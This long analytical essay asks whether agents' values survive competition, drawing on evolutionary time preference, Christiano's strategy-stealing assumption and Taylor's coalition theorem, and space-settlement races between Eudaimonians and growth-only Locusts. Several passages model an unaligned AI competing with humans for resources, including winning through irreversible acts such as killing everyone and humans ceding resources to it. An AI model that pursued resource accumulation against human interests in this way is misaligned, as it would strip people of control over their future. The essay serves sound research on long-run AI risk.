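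Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that when individuals face independent risks, evolution selects for discounting at the sum of the death rate and the population growth rate. Growth matters because one birth is a smaller share of a larger population. If the population grows by 3% a year, a birth next year is worth about 3% less than a birth now, and a 2% chance of dying first reduces its value by roughly another 2%. An agent that cared only about its share of the distant future, with no preference for earlier dates as such, would behave the same way. Shared uncertainty about survival rates, such as from the risk of drought, raises the discount rate above this sum.

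Human impatience still seems too high. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) cites death rates among hunter-gatherers of about 1% a year at age ten and 4% at sixty. The human population must have grown by almost nothing on average over the last 1.8 million years. Yet experiments tend to find discount rates above the sum of the death rate and the growth rate. The paper explains this by how income changes over life. A young adult who expects to have more later gains less from saving, while an old person whose income is falling may look surprisingly patient.

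### Agents that copy themselves

The factor of two in Rogers's model comes from sexual reproduction. If an offspring carries a fraction *r* of its parent's genes, the first term in his formula becomes −(ln *r*)/*T*. For an exact copy, *r* is 1 and the term disappears, as Rogers noted. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* reaches a similar result in a single-sex model, where the interest rate equals the population growth rate. It seems to follow that agents that can copy themselves exactly would evolve to be more patient than people.

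Later work makes this less certain. Robson and colleagues compared otherwise similar sexual and asexual populations and found that sex may make adults more patient. A parent who shares only half of her genes with her newborn keeps more of her resources for her own survival, so she is more likely to be alive next year and has more reason to care about it. Exact copying removes that effect along with the factor of two, so we can't tell from copying alone whether the agents will be patient.

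The death rate of self-copying agents may matter more. A program that keeps backups need not age, but its owners can replace it. If they replace a fifth of such programs each year with unrelated ones, the death rate is 20%, far above that of hunter-gatherers, and the basic biological model would predict very impatient programs. If each replacement instead inherits its predecessor's values, the replacement does not count as a death in the relevant sense. The degree of patience that selection produces in self-copying agents therefore depends partly on how closely their successors resemble them.

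### Hanson on long-term planners

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that competition will eventually produce agents that plan far ahead. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online mailing list, Hanson (1997) combined Blume and Easley's first model with the evolutionary work on discounting. He expected the longer horizon of asexual reproduction to win as people found ways to exchange information other than through sexual reproduction. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". In a follow-up, he thought the same analysis would apply whether agents cloned themselves or designed their offspring, and he expected them to grow as fast as possible.

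In a later message, Hanson quotes an objection from Peter McCluskey. McCluskey wrote that DNA could always have copied itself without sex, but it evolved sexual reproduction, which takes more resources, because that method adapts better. The objection is weaker if agents can adopt useful innovations from one another without mixing their values, as a firm can buy new software and keep its charter.

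Culture might also select for less patience. Hanson said that a meme, an idea that spreads from person to person, would favour even more impatience than a gene if it had only a 10% chance of being present in a future host. A gene has an even chance of passing to each child. With 30-year generations, Rogers's formula gives a discount rate of 7.7% a year for the meme and 2.3% for the gene.

Hanson (2003), in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, took Blume and Easley's later theorem to suggest that our descendants will not discount future consumption at all. But the theorem covers only selection among the traders already present. If the most patient of them has a discount factor (β) of 0.97, she wins, and β stays at 0.97 until someone more patient appears. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires more patient traders to keep appearing, as well as selection among them.

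He set out the broader historical case in *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Animals evolved brains that could plan through part of a chase. Farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring, and modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years. He argues that if competition keeps rewarding longer views, units that plan effectively for the distant future will eventually appear and dominate. He considers this very good news because a world run by such units would no longer neglect risks to its own future.

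The obvious difficulty is that competition has already been going on for billions of years. Returns on investment have long been above the rate of economic growth. At a return of 5% in an economy growing at 3%, a fund that began with one part in 100,000 of all wealth and reinvested everything would own nearly all of it after about 600 years, yet no such fund exists. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control how much people discount the future. Human long-term plans may be so unreliable, and stored wealth so easy to steal, that groups have learned not to depend on either. Or cultures may be slow to learn, and may have found ways to act for the long run only in certain areas, such as winning converts. Hanson leans towards the last explanation.

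A reader of that post replied that ageing accounts for most discounting, since people have less use for wealth when they are old. Creatures that reproduce without sex also age, so on this view exact copying would change discounting little. The argument would not apply to agents that did not age.

His second explanation seems the most damaging to the forecast. A long-term plan succeeds only if the people who later control the money still want to carry it out, and better forecasting doesn't guarantee that. Overcoming Bias suggests creating organisations that are free from tight human control and selecting them for better long-term views. Hanson admits that he hesitates to build powerful entities whose preferences conflict with those of living people.

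### Neutral tastes and costly impatience

Together, the market models support the view that agents can partly separate their values from their success. Firm B, which favours medicine, and firm C, which favours opera, keep pace with each other only if they are equally patient and well informed. If B is less patient, it falls behind C, and medicine loses out to opera.

Some values make people impatient because they concern things that must be done soon. A donor who wants to save the children who have malaria this year can't wait a century, however little she discounts the future, while one who wants the disease eradicated at any date can. In a market the two would look like people with different discount factors, even if both think a life matters equally whenever it is lived.

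How much the surviving tastes affect the world depends on whether saving can increase production. In the simplest version of the theorem, a fixed supply of goods arrives each year. As patient traders take over, they bid up the price of future goods but still consume the whole supply. If savings can always buy more machines at the same rate of return, patient traders consume less and the economy grows faster. A trader with logarithmic utility and a β of 0.97 then spends 3% of her wealth each year, and one with a β of 0.999 spends 0.1%. As β approaches 1, the amount she spends on opera or medicine in any given year approaches zero.

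## Can an agent compete first and pursue its values later?

According to the deferral argument, an agent can compete now as a pure competitor would and spend the gains on its values later. For example, a trader can spend almost nothing on opera this year and far more on it later.

Suppose Firms A and B each start with $1 million. If B gives away a fifth of its profit every year for a century, it gives $12.4 million in all and still has $50.5 million in capital. If B gives nothing until year 100, it stays as large as A throughout and then has $131.5 million to spend on malaria, more than twice the total it would have given and kept by donating every year.

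The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes resources. Spending on the goal early would leave an agent with a smaller share of resources when the future is decided, so the agent waits until the contest ends or until spending no longer weakens its competitive position. Until then, its values don't affect its growth.

### Christiano's first version

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) imagines one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first would be foolish to start by making people happy while the second expanded unchecked. Instead, she would gather resources much as he does, or organise others to stop him, so that she could eventually use a reasonable share of resources to create the world she wants.

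History looks very different from this, and Christiano offers two explanations. First, animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from a distant result. They follow short-range drives such as hunger, and evolution has favoured the drives that happen to make them multiply. Second, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand as a means to something else without compromising their original aims.

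His other explanation is that nobody has been able to pass on values intact. Children copy their parents' values poorly. A foundation can grow only by hiring, and new staff slowly pull its aims back towards those common among the people it can hire.

Both obstacles could disappear if people built machines that plan over long periods and choose their successors' values. Selection would then favour patient agents, much as in the market models, whatever else they wanted. Christiano expected the same outside markets. People who care about the future might have more children to influence it, and politicians who care about government in a hundred years would use their influence to shape it instead of to win today.

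Christiano was optimistic about the result because he thought that people tend to favour generous outcomes when they consider the far future, and that these long-range preferences would be the ones to last. Deferral alone doesn't justify this optimism, because it would protect a patient sadist's share just as well as a patient donor's.

*Should we expect the future to be good* identifies an unstated premise in Christiano's 2013 argument, that each generation creates the next and guides it by its own values. A reader of *Why might the future be good?* raised a related doubt, that the first machines people can build with long-range plans and stable values may be too inefficient to survive against rivals built in other ways. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run and could win only through something irreversible, such as killing everyone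 else. That is a large exception, because a single such win would be enough.

### The proof from game theory

Christiano later named the idea after a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. If it called for a square she had already taken, she could mark any free square, because an extra cross can't harm her position. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

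The proof works only if both players have the same moves available, with the same results, and an extra move is never a disadvantage. Chess doesn't qualify, because a player can reach a position where every legal move makes their position worse. Go as people usually play it doesn't qualify either, because the second player gets bonus points for moving second.

Competition between firms or states is even further from these conditions. There are usually more than two competitors, they act at the same time, and they start with different locations, allies and weaknesses. Each ends up with a share of something, whereas a game of noughts and crosses ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The proof also shows only that the second player has no guaranteed win. It doesn't show how the first player should play, and a firm can lose badly because it never finds a good plan that exists.

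### Ninety-nine groups

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor made an argument that fits real competition better. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, each of *n* players chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total of 1 among themselves. The division can depend on a fact *X* that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, using a rule that may involve chance.

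Taylor proves that a coalition can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever *X* turns out to be, if it contains at least that fraction of the players and knows the rule the other players are using. Here *k* is a whole number greater than 1.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this to a world in which an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from people's, controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. Here *k* is 100. The humans form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group independently follows the AI's rule. By symmetry, all 100 parties expect the same share. The shares add up to 100%, so each party expects 1%, and humans together expect 99%.

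To see why *X* drops out, suppose a treasure lies under one of ten fields. Each of a hundred parties, made up of the AI and human groups, may dig in one field. Those who pick the right field split the treasure, and if nobody does, all hundred split it. The AI gives each field some probability of being chosen, perhaps based on a theory about where treasure tends to be. Each human group draws its own field using the same probabilities. Wherever the treasure lies, each group is exactly as likely to dig there as the AI, even if no human understands the AI's theory.

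Taylor also considers that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. This would be a problem if all 99% of the humans had to share one secret. But her proof requires coordination only within groups the size of the opposing coalition, so the humans don't need to keep secrets better than the AI does.

The guarantee is weaker for narrow majorities. A coalition with 66% of the players can form only one group as large as the other 34%, with 32% left over, so the theorem guarantees it just half the total. A comment on Taylor's post points out that a stronger guarantee isn't possible, because in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds can't get more than half. Rounding down to a whole number of groups matters little for large majorities, and a coalition with 98.9% of the players is still guaranteed 98.89% of the total.

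### Why a minority may be unable to copy

Taylor found no such protection for a coalition with fewer than half the players. In one of her games, each player names a number from 1 to *k*, and those who named the most common number split everything. Suppose there are 100 players and 1,000 numbers. A coalition of 51 can pick a number at random and all name it. The other 49 have to guess that number, and on average they get less than 0.1% of the total between them. They could also agree on a random number and all name it, but the 51 would still outnumber them.

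Some ordinary strategies also work better for agents whose values are more widely shared. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 merchants care about medicine and 10 about opera, and each gives better terms to merchants who share her cause. A medicine merchant gets better terms from 89 others, and an opera merchant from 9. If the opera merchants had started the practice, the medicine merchants could have copied it and gained more from it than the opera merchants did. Christiano concludes that a majority can copy this kind of strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. If a strategy simply makes money, however, anyone can copy it by investing in the same things and putting the profits into a different account.

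This means the argument is most useful to humans in a world with advanced AI if they already control most resources, which is when they need it least. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, agreed that people would probably keep 99% of resources if they already held 99%, knew how to align AI and didn't fight among themselves. But he usually worries about futures in which people fail to align AI, deploy it anyway, and unaligned systems get most of the resources, which would make humans the minority coalition.

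### The strategy-stealing assumption

The symmetry in Taylor's game helps humans in the real world only if each human group can do as well as an AI with the same resources. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that each group can, at least in gaining flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Christiano specifies flexible influence because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

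He also argues that the contest resembles dividing a fixed total. Going faster might bring the settlement of space forward by decades, but astronomical events take billions of years, so arriving a little later loses little. Unless they cause extinction, our decisions therefore mostly affect how much weight each party's preferences have in the end. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, notes that Taylor's result holds only if the total is fixed, and that in real contests it may not be, for instance when one side threatens to destroy what both sides want.

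The word "stealing" suggests that the humans watch the AI and imitate it. Taylor sees a difficulty with this, because what an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it has. A copper miner in Chile can't gain resources by casting nets as a Norwegian fishing fleet does. An "action" in her game therefore has to be a method for turning one's own circumstances into a plan, and she doesn't think it's obvious how anyone could learn such a method by watching a rival.

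Christiano says in the comments on his essay that the humans' AI wouldn't literally copy the unaligned AI, but would find its plans by whatever procedure the unaligned AI used. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the procedures can't be identical, since one AI is planning for a fixed goal and the other is gathering resources for people who haven't settled on a goal. He compared the humans to a person playing chess against a far stronger program. The person may know that the program is taking better positions, but can't do the same without handing every decision to their own program that plays directly to win.

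Christiano answered that even an AI that understood nothing about its users could look for plans that are useful for many different long-term goals. This argument works well for gaining money, energy and technology. It is less convincing when the best plan depends on knowing exactly what one wants, because the AI with the fixed goal can then give up whatever doesn't serve that goal.

### Divided attention

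People also want things for the present, while an AI might care only about the distant future. Christiano's simplest approximation counts only the part of each party's preferences that concerns the long term. Suppose the AI devotes all of its 1% to the future and humans devote a tenth of their 99%. The AI's share of long-run influence is then

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

The AI's share would be 2% if humans devoted half their resources to the future, and just over 50% if they devoted only 1%.

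Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage for the AI, but whether he is right depends on how humans divide their resources. Suppose humans start with 99 units and the AI with 1. If humans spend nine tenths of their resources now and reinvest all the rest, their remaining 9.9 units grow as fast as the AI's single unit, and the AI's share of the total stays at about 9%. If humans instead invest everything at 5% a year and spend nine tenths of each year's profit, their fund grows at 0.5% a year while the AI's grows at 5%, and the AI overtakes them in about 105 years.

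We'd expect an agent with settled preferences to split its resources only once. It resembles a household in which an impatient member and a patient one keep separate accounts. Once the impatient member has run his account down, the household invests as the patient member would alone. But each new generation of humans may want nine tenths of its inheritance for itself. After a second split, humans would have 0.99 units against the AI's 1, and the AI would hold half of all long-run influence. After a third, it would hold 91%. Wei Dai wrote more generally that the loss may recur if people's values are not consistent over time.

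He also thought that the word "one-time" made the loss sound too small. People might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, but they couldn't recover what they had already spent. Christiano replied that he shared the worry about people neglecting the future. He was particularly concerned that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which would increase the AI's share and reduce their own.

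### Keeping influence and using it well

Wei Dai noticed that people used "strategy-stealing assumption" for two claims. One is that humans can capture as much flexible influence as an AI with similar resources. The other adds that, given what the universe and our values are like, capturing this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome.

An agent that competes first can keep its influence and still lose something by waiting to pursue its values. A donor who wants to save this year's malaria patients gains nothing from having a fortune in a hundred years. Wei Dai suggested that some very important decisions may also have to be made early, before an agent has done much thinking or computing. A group that put off these decisions in order to compete might miss its best opportunity, even if it kept all its influence.

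Even if no decisions are urgent, people with 99% of the influence get 99% of what they want only if value rises in proportion to resources. Someone who wants just one comfortable planet loses nothing when an AI takes 1% of the stars, but someone who wants no torture anywhere could lose almost everything if the AI uses its 1% for torture.

Christiano acknowledges that there is no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning how to align it. Building such an AI would then be a good strategy only for someone who happened to share its goals. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. Carlsmith is less confident in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, where he thinks the assumption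 may well be false in important ways.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. An approximation that is off by a few per cent is good enough for judging whether humans would keep most of their influence over the next few decades. But if the error recurs every year, as when humans spend most of their profits, its effects accumulate and eventually determine who holds everything.

### What the argument needs

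Deferral requires foresight and self-control. B's owners may know that waiting is the better strategy and still donate after visiting a malaria ward. Contracts and trusts can give people some help with self-control, but only while courts enforce them.

The agent's gains also have to last, in a form it can later use for something else. An agent can usually save money for a century, unless someone steals it or a government takes it, but a lead in some technology may last only a few years. If the contest rewards a form of power that is useful only for winning more contests, such as an army that can conquer but not build, B could keep pace to the end and still have little to spend on medicine.

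Whoever controls those gains at the end must still share the agent's values. If B's board in year 100 prefers yachts, it will spend the gains on yachts instead of on what the founders valued. This failure is easy to miss because it leaves B's share of the economy intact, whereas a lack of self-control would show up in the accounts within a few years.

Competing first and pursuing values later also requires that the best strategies be open to agents with any values. If a firm would grow fastest by selling medicines that poison some buyers, an owner who started it to save lives can't adopt that strategy and defer her values, because adopting it already violates them. The malaria charity and the opera company may therefore differ in which strategies they can adopt, even if they are equally patient.

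Finally, there must be a time when B stops waiting and spends its resources on its values. The other conditions all concern whether B can wait successfully, and B could meet them all by waiting forever and never pursuing its values.

### When the time to spend never comes

Suppose B's owners want to do as much as they can about malaria and don't mind when they do it. In year 100 they have $131.5 million. If they wait until year 101, they will have $138.1 million, so they wait. The same reasoning applies every year after that for as long as B earns 5%, so no year is the best one to give. Owners who compare each year only with the next will therefore never give anything, even though giving in any year would be better than never giving.

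Suppose A's owners have growth-only values, meaning that they value expansion and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Both firms' owners reinvest everything, and the firms make the same investments, pay the same wages and buy the same rivals. B's owners would act differently if the time to spend came, but it never does, so no outside observer can tell the firms apart. By the definition of decoupling, the argument succeeds completely because competition hasn't changed the mix of values, even though B's owners have never paid for any malaria treatment.

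A contest might end because the competitors have claimed everything within reach and further investment earns nothing, because one side wins outright, or because all sides make an agreement they can enforce. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants paperclips, both of which do the same things until the end. The contest has to end for both of them. If one side turns its capital into hospitals while its rival goes on building an army, the rival may take the hospitals. The hardest test is a race to settle space against rivals that want only growth, because they have no later use for resources that would give them a reason to stop.

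Risk can also give B a reason to spend. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that B loses its fund or that the people in charge stop caring about malaria. Waiting another year multiplies the expected gift by 1.05 × (1 − *h*), which increases it only if *h* is below about 4.8%. If *h* is higher, B should give everything away at once. A's owners don't mind who succeeds them as long as the firm keeps growing, so they can ignore the second of these risks and carry on.

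Waiting can be the better choice for B even if it usually ends in failure. With a yearly risk of 3%, each year of delay raises the expected gift by nearly 2%. After a century, the expected gift is about $6.3 million, compared with the $1 million B could have given at the start. But there is only about a 5% chance that the fund will still exist then and be controlled by people who still care about malaria.

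## What if a rival wants nothing but growth?

A rival that values only growth would be most dangerous in a race to settle space, where whoever reaches a galaxy first may keep it for good. But physics limits how far that race can go, so we can estimate what a patient agent would lose.

### Why the frontier rewards waste

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers spreading from star to star. A probe, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds a colony from local materials and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that no one has reached, so the first seed to land takes it. Hanson also assumes that colonists vary in how they behave, that colonies act independently, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

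Under these assumptions, only one of the seeds that a frontier colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two succeed, so that its descendants double in number every generation while keeping up with the front. It could launch earlier with half as many seeds, or build faster seeds that fail twice as often, and still replace itself. Its descendants would then pull ahead of everyone who didn't do the same. Settlers keep trading spare growth for speed until none is left, and by then the colony's whole output goes into moving the front forward.

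Colonists who fall behind try to catch up, so they don't stay to build anything lasting either. They use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore the rest, which Hanson compares to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A slower wave of colonists with other preferences could follow and live on what remains. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half the volume that the first wave does.

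Patience was enough to win in the market models, but it isn't enough here. Hanson's colonists are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the moving front, and they discount returns that arrive behind it. A settler who wants to enjoy a star system in a billion years may be just as patient, but she falls behind if she holds back resources for that purpose.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

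Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future and advanced AI, responded to this picture in a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could travel at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating those happy lives.

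Having a purpose would barely slow a probe down. Any probe that can cross space and copy itself needs an AI, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to that data. The engines, shielding and factories could weigh far more than the data, so the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or about four days of travel. Shulman expected chance factors such as meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars to matter much more.

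He also thought the Eudaimonians would have less reason to burn resources as the universe filled up. Suppose burning one oasis raises their chance of winning a region by one in 10,000. If the region contains a million unclaimed oases, they gain a hundred on average and should burn it. If only a thousand are left, they gain a tenth of an oasis on average and should keep the one they have. A Locust would burn it in either case. Shulman suggested, for example, that Locusts might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, in order to send the frontier advice that briefly increases its speed by one part in a trillion.

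Hanson replied in the comments that this could work for a group that controlled a large part of the initial frontier and was patient enough to compete as aggressively as the rest, but that it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. This is a good reply to Hanson's point about temperament, but it works only if the program survives copying, which another commenter doubted. That commenter also asked whether settlers could defend what they had captured, and why anyone would spend resources to create happiness in galaxies they would never see.

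Hanson's later work partly supports Shulman. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) found that a line of colonists can stay at the front for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a tiny fraction of its resources behind. The colonists who remain can then develop their oasis and resettle abandoned ones nearby. Selection only weakly penalises leaving so little behind, so the somewhat arbitrary habits of these colonists' ancestors would determine what most of settled space was like. Values could therefore have the same influence if they barely slow the front.

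### How slow is too slow?

Let the two civilisations start a distance *d* apart, and let the faster one travel *k* times as fast. The slower one arrives first at every point that is more than *k* times as far from its rival's home as from its own. These points form a sphere of radius

*kd*/(*k*² − 1).

The slower side's home lies just inside the edge nearest its rival. With *d* equal to 10 light-years, a 1% disadvantage leaves that side a sphere with a radius of about 500 light-years, a tiny part of a single galaxy. A disadvantage of one part in a trillion leaves it a sphere with a radius of about 5 trillion light-years.

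The second sphere is far larger than the region anyone can reach. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so even a traveller moving at the speed of light could never reach the more distant galaxies. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at about 4.71 billion parsecs, or roughly 15.4 billion light-years. The slower side's sphere has this radius when its speed disadvantage is about three parts in ten billion.

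| Speed disadvantage | Radius of the slower side's sphere | Share of reachable volume it settles first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 light-years | practically none |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion light-years | 3% |
| 3 in 10 billion | about 15 billion light-years | about 31% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 50 billion light-years | 44% |
| 1 in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | 49.9% |

Even at the break-even point, the slower side gets less than half, because part of its sphere lies beyond the reachable limit. These figures assume space is static apart from that limit. Accounting for expansion would change them somewhat, but the difference between 1% and a trillionth is too large for that to reverse the result.

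At close to light speed, the slower side's share depends on its total delay compared with the initial separation. A side that is slower by a trillionth falls less than six days behind over 15.4 billion light-years, while the initial separation takes ten years to cross. A late start can reduce its share much more. If the sides are equally fast but one launches a year late, its share falls from 50% to 45%. If it launches five years late, it gets 25%, and if it launches ten years late, it gets nothing beyond its own neighbourhood.

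So carrying their values with them would barely hold the Eudaimonians back, but spending ten years debating what those values should be would put them too far behind. Under Shulman's proposal, the probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders instead of a full account of a good life. The Eudaimonians could then launch at once, finish the debate while the probes were in flight, and send the orders after them.

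The result also depends heavily on where the rivals start. If they start in the same solar system, only a light-hour apart, a disadvantage of a trillionth means the slower side keeps only a sphere with a radius of 57 million light-years, less than a ten-millionth of the reachable volume. Shulman's argument then relies on random variation in arrival times. If they vary by years for unrelated reasons, a six-day delay will decide very few races. A steady difference in resources would be more serious. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place and can see each other's plans, and finds that the one with more resources wins everything, because it can send a faster probe to every target.

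### What burning a galaxy would buy

Carlsmith thinks the contest might be less even than Shulman suggests. In his example, the Locusts burn each new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. He thinks this would be crazy for anyone who wanted to use the galaxies, even an AI that wanted to turn them into paperclips.

Early in the race, though, the Eudaimonians should burn galaxies too if they have no other way to keep up, because a 1% disadvantage from the start would lose them practically everything. They would have to decide when to stop. Suppose both sides burn every galaxy until they are halfway to the reachable limit, and the Eudaimonians then continue 1% more slowly than the Locusts. The inner half of the radius contains only an eighth of the volume, so the Eudaimonians have burned an eighth of their side. The Locusts then spread around the border and take about 3% of the total reachable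 volume from them. The Eudaimonians still end up with about 41% of the total, unburned, compared with 50% if both sides had divided it equally without waste.

In this simple model, a growth-only rival makes the race more wasteful but doesn't ruin an agent that knows when to stop. The calculation assumes that both sides were equal until the halfway point and that nobody can seize a settled galaxy.

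An extra 1% of speed may also be impossible, since a probe already travelling at more than about 99% of the speed of light can't go 1% faster, however much energy its makers use. Sandberg describes lower practical limits too. At very high speeds, a collision with a grain of dust can destroy a probe, and interstellar gas hits it like a beam of radiation. Once both sides have reached such a limit, more energy doesn't help either of them. Sandberg finds that even a large increase in the energy of each probe requires material from only a small region of space, and concludes that fast settlement need not waste a significant share of the resources it reaches.

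Time spent at stops makes more of a difference. Suppose each new colony takes 40 years to harness local resources, a figure Sandberg takes from earlier work. If the next star is ten light-years away, each cycle takes about 50 years at near-light speed. Shortening the stop by 1% then makes the front 0.8% faster, so burning an oasis to save a few months could be decisive. If the next stop is a billion light-years away, the same saving speeds up the front by only four parts in ten billion, which is close to the break-even point.

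Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Shulman therefore depends on the length of the journeys. Hanson's settlers make short trips over many generations, and selection can act on each one. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) describes a civilisation that launches probes from one solar system directly to other galaxies. This would leave few generations for selection to act on and few galaxies to burn on the way. But Hanson assumed in 2008 that no seed could reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in a single voyage, and nobody has tested whether a machine can.

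A speed limit doesn't remove every incentive to waste material. Sandberg points out that a side that can no longer build faster probes may send huge numbers of them instead, hoping that one gets lucky, and this can use up any amount of material. The Eudaimonians would stop when the expected gain from another probe was worth less to them than the material it required, but the Locusts would keep going because they would have no other use for the material.

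### A rival with no reason to agree

If the Eudaimonians were racing a civilisation that wanted paperclips, both sides would prefer to burn fewer resources. They could agree to travel a little more slowly and share what they saved, just as the fish farmers could agree to filter their waste. Carlsmith's Locusts would gain nothing from such a deal, because burning galaxies is part of what they want.

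The Eudaimonians might offer the Locusts some galaxies to burn in exchange for a slower race. This could appeal to Locusts that cared about the total amount they consumed, but not to Shulman's Locusts, which care about speed itself.

Even willing parties would find an agreement hard to enforce. Hanson and Wei Dai discussed this problem in 1998. If someone broke a treaty and slipped ahead of the agreed colonisation front, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead. Wei Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. The launching parties would therefore need to build the treaty into their probes before launch, and it would work only if all of them accepted it.

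It isn't obvious that anyone would create a civilisation of Locusts. Shulman argued that sending out the first probes would take a huge effort, and that people would be reluctant to do that for machines that only reproduce. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers defence, scientific information or things they valued. In a Q&A after his talk, Carlsmith admitted that it was a little like cheating to pick, from all possible value systems, the one best suited to defeating the deferral argument. The competitors that actually arise might not hold those values.

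But he also thought competition could push agents part of the way there. An agent that comes to enjoy gaining power as well as using it has a small advantage, and so do its successors if they enjoy it more. Such an agent would still value using a galaxy, so it might accept a treaty that a true Locust would refuse. Copying errors could also produce Locusts within a Eudaimonian fleet. If journeys are short and there are many generations, a few Locusts could be enough to dominate the frontier. Hanson wrote in 2008 that one or two colonists who wanted to win whatever it took might do this, given enough generations.

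### Can settlers defend what they reach?

All of these figures depend on the assumption that whoever reaches a place first keeps it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and reasoned that leaving Locusts entirely unrestrained might therefore lose about 20% of the value of the future. That estimate is based on the future being nearly safe if defence has the advantage and nearly worthless if it doesn't. The 80% is a personal judgement, and Carlsmith said in the talk that people's confidence on the subject surprised him.

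There are good reasons to expect defence to take fewer resources than attack. Hanson argued in 2008 that even a moderately developed colony could defeat an invasion with far fewer resources than the attackers had used. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, which would leave the invaders with a loss. This threat should deter a Locust that wants its own territory to grow, because a failed invasion slows its growth. It wouldn't deter one that wanted resources consumed and didn't care who consumed them.

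In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge considers two mature civilisations, one controlling the energy of the Milky Way and the other that of Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. An attacker could use lasers, projectiles moving at close to the speed of light, or invasion ships. A laser gives no warning, but its operators see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but a habitat that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere by then.

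In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge explains that invasion ships have to carry the fuel they need to slow down. According to Sandberg's equations, a ship travelling at 87% of the speed of light must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to be able to stop if it has a perfect engine, and about 64,000 times as much if it has a fusion engine. Settlers bound for an empty galaxy face the same problem, but their payload can be small (Sandberg cites one design of 30 grams), while an invader has to bring enough to defeat the industry of a whole galaxy.

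The anonymous critique *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* lists nine objections to Millidge's physics, three of them major. One is that laser beams spread with distance. An infrared beam from a mirror a kilometre wide would be roughly 160 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun when it reached Andromeda. Attackers would need an array of mirrors across a vast area to focus it. This objection weakens one of Millidge's steps but supports his conclusion, because the attacker has to fire over the longer distance.

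Millidge makes exceptions for an attacker that hates the defender enough to fight at a loss, and for a young civilisation that hasn't yet prepared its defences. A Locust need not hate its rivals that much, although Carlsmith imagines Locusts that enjoy building weapons for their own sake. Every new colony starts without prepared defences, so if Locust and Eudaimonian probes reach a galaxy within days of each other, neither has an established position to defend.

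The size of the defender's advantage also matters. Suppose each unit of resources put into defence cancels a hundred put into attack. If a Locust civilisation of equal size puts everything into weapons, the Eudaimonians need only 1% of their resources to hold it off. If each unit cancels only two, they need half. If it cancels just one, they need everything, which leaves nothing for happy lives even though they never lose a battle. Three Locust civilisations of that size attacking together would triple the defence needed.

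Some of the Eudaimonians' goals would make defence harder. Sandberg cites work suggesting that using resources in the far future could yield up to 10³⁰ times as much value as using them early. Settlers who wanted this would have to guard their resources for an immense time. Shulman accepted that the need for defence could interfere with such plans, but thought settlers could at least use their resources quickly. They would then keep their territory but lose most of the value they had hoped to gain by waiting.

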